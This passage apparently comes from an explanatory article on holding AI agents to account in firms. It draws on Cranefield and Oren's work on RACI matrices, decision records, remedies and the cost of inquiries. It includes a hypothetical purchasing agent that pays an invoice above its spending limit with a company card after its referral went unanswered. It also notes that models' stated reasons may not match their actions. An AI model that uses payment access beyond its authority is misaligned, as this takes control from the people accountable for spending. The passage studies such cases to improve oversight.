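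They mention a tool from business management that fits the invoice well, the RACI matrix, which records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several parties can share the work and so be responsible. Only one is accountable, the person with the authority to say yes or no. The first two columns of the matrix might look like this in the invented firm:

| Activity | Responsible | Accountable |
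|---|---|---|
| Giving one agent both roles | identity administrator | finance director |
| Paying invoices within the limit | the agent | purchasing manager |
| Deciding on invoices above the limit | budget manager | finance director |
| Keeping the limit in the gateway correct | software team | finance director |

The agent appears only in the first of these columns. It can explain a payment, but it had no say in whether it should hold two conflicting roles. If the conflict between those roles caused the breach, the questions should go first to the finance director.

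An agent also needs records to explain its decisions. Cranefield and Oren suggest keeping the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons and the results, though they acknowledge that nobody can be sure in advance which facts will matter. A language model's stated reasons deserve less weight than the other records, because models sometimes act in ways that don't match their reasoning. The gateway and the workflow, not the model, should record the facts and results.

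In this case, the inquiry might find that the agent had referred the invoice to the budget manager, received no reply, and used a company card on the fifth day because the electricity company had threatened to cut off supply. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, compensating those harmed, sanctioning those responsible and preventing a repetition. Here the firm could approve the payment retrospectively, remove the agent's access to the card and appoint a deputy for the budget manager. Sanctioning the agent would achieve little. Cranefield and Oren stress that a remedy may be necessary even when the party that gave the account was not at fault.

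Baldoni and co-authors, whose work Cranefield and Oren survey, propose a principle that would have raised the issue earlier. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it may state what it needs before accepting them. The buyer could accept the €1,400 invoice on condition that it receives the right to pay that amount. If the firm refuses, the agent does not take on the duty. If the agent asks for too little and the firm accepts its terms, the agent is accountable because it declared an impossible goal possible.

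That last part is too harsh for today's language models, which rarely report a conflict even when they can recognize it. It makes more sense for the workflow to state the requirement on the agent's behalf, as the trial request does. If the workflow then assigns an impossible task, whoever maintains the workflow is at fault.

Some breaches are not worth an inquiry. Cranefield and Oren weigh the effort an inquiry takes against its likely benefit, using the example of a taxi that arrives at the airport 31 minutes late. Holding the driver to account may not be worth the effort unless the passenger misses an expensive flight. Similarly, an invoice paid an hour late may not need investigating unless it happens every week.

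Inquiries can also make an organization worse. Cranefield and Oren describe a hypothetical earthquake rescue in which an operator responds to a late delivery by ordering drones to map the area more often and postpone their maintenance. Several drones stop working a few days later, and a supervisor adds a norm requiring the operator to consult a technician first. Cranefield and Oren warn that organizations tend to accumulate procedures this way, and recommend aiming each remedy at the agents that need it. If an agent makes one unauthorized card payment, the firm should take away that agent's card before requiring a second signature on every invoice.
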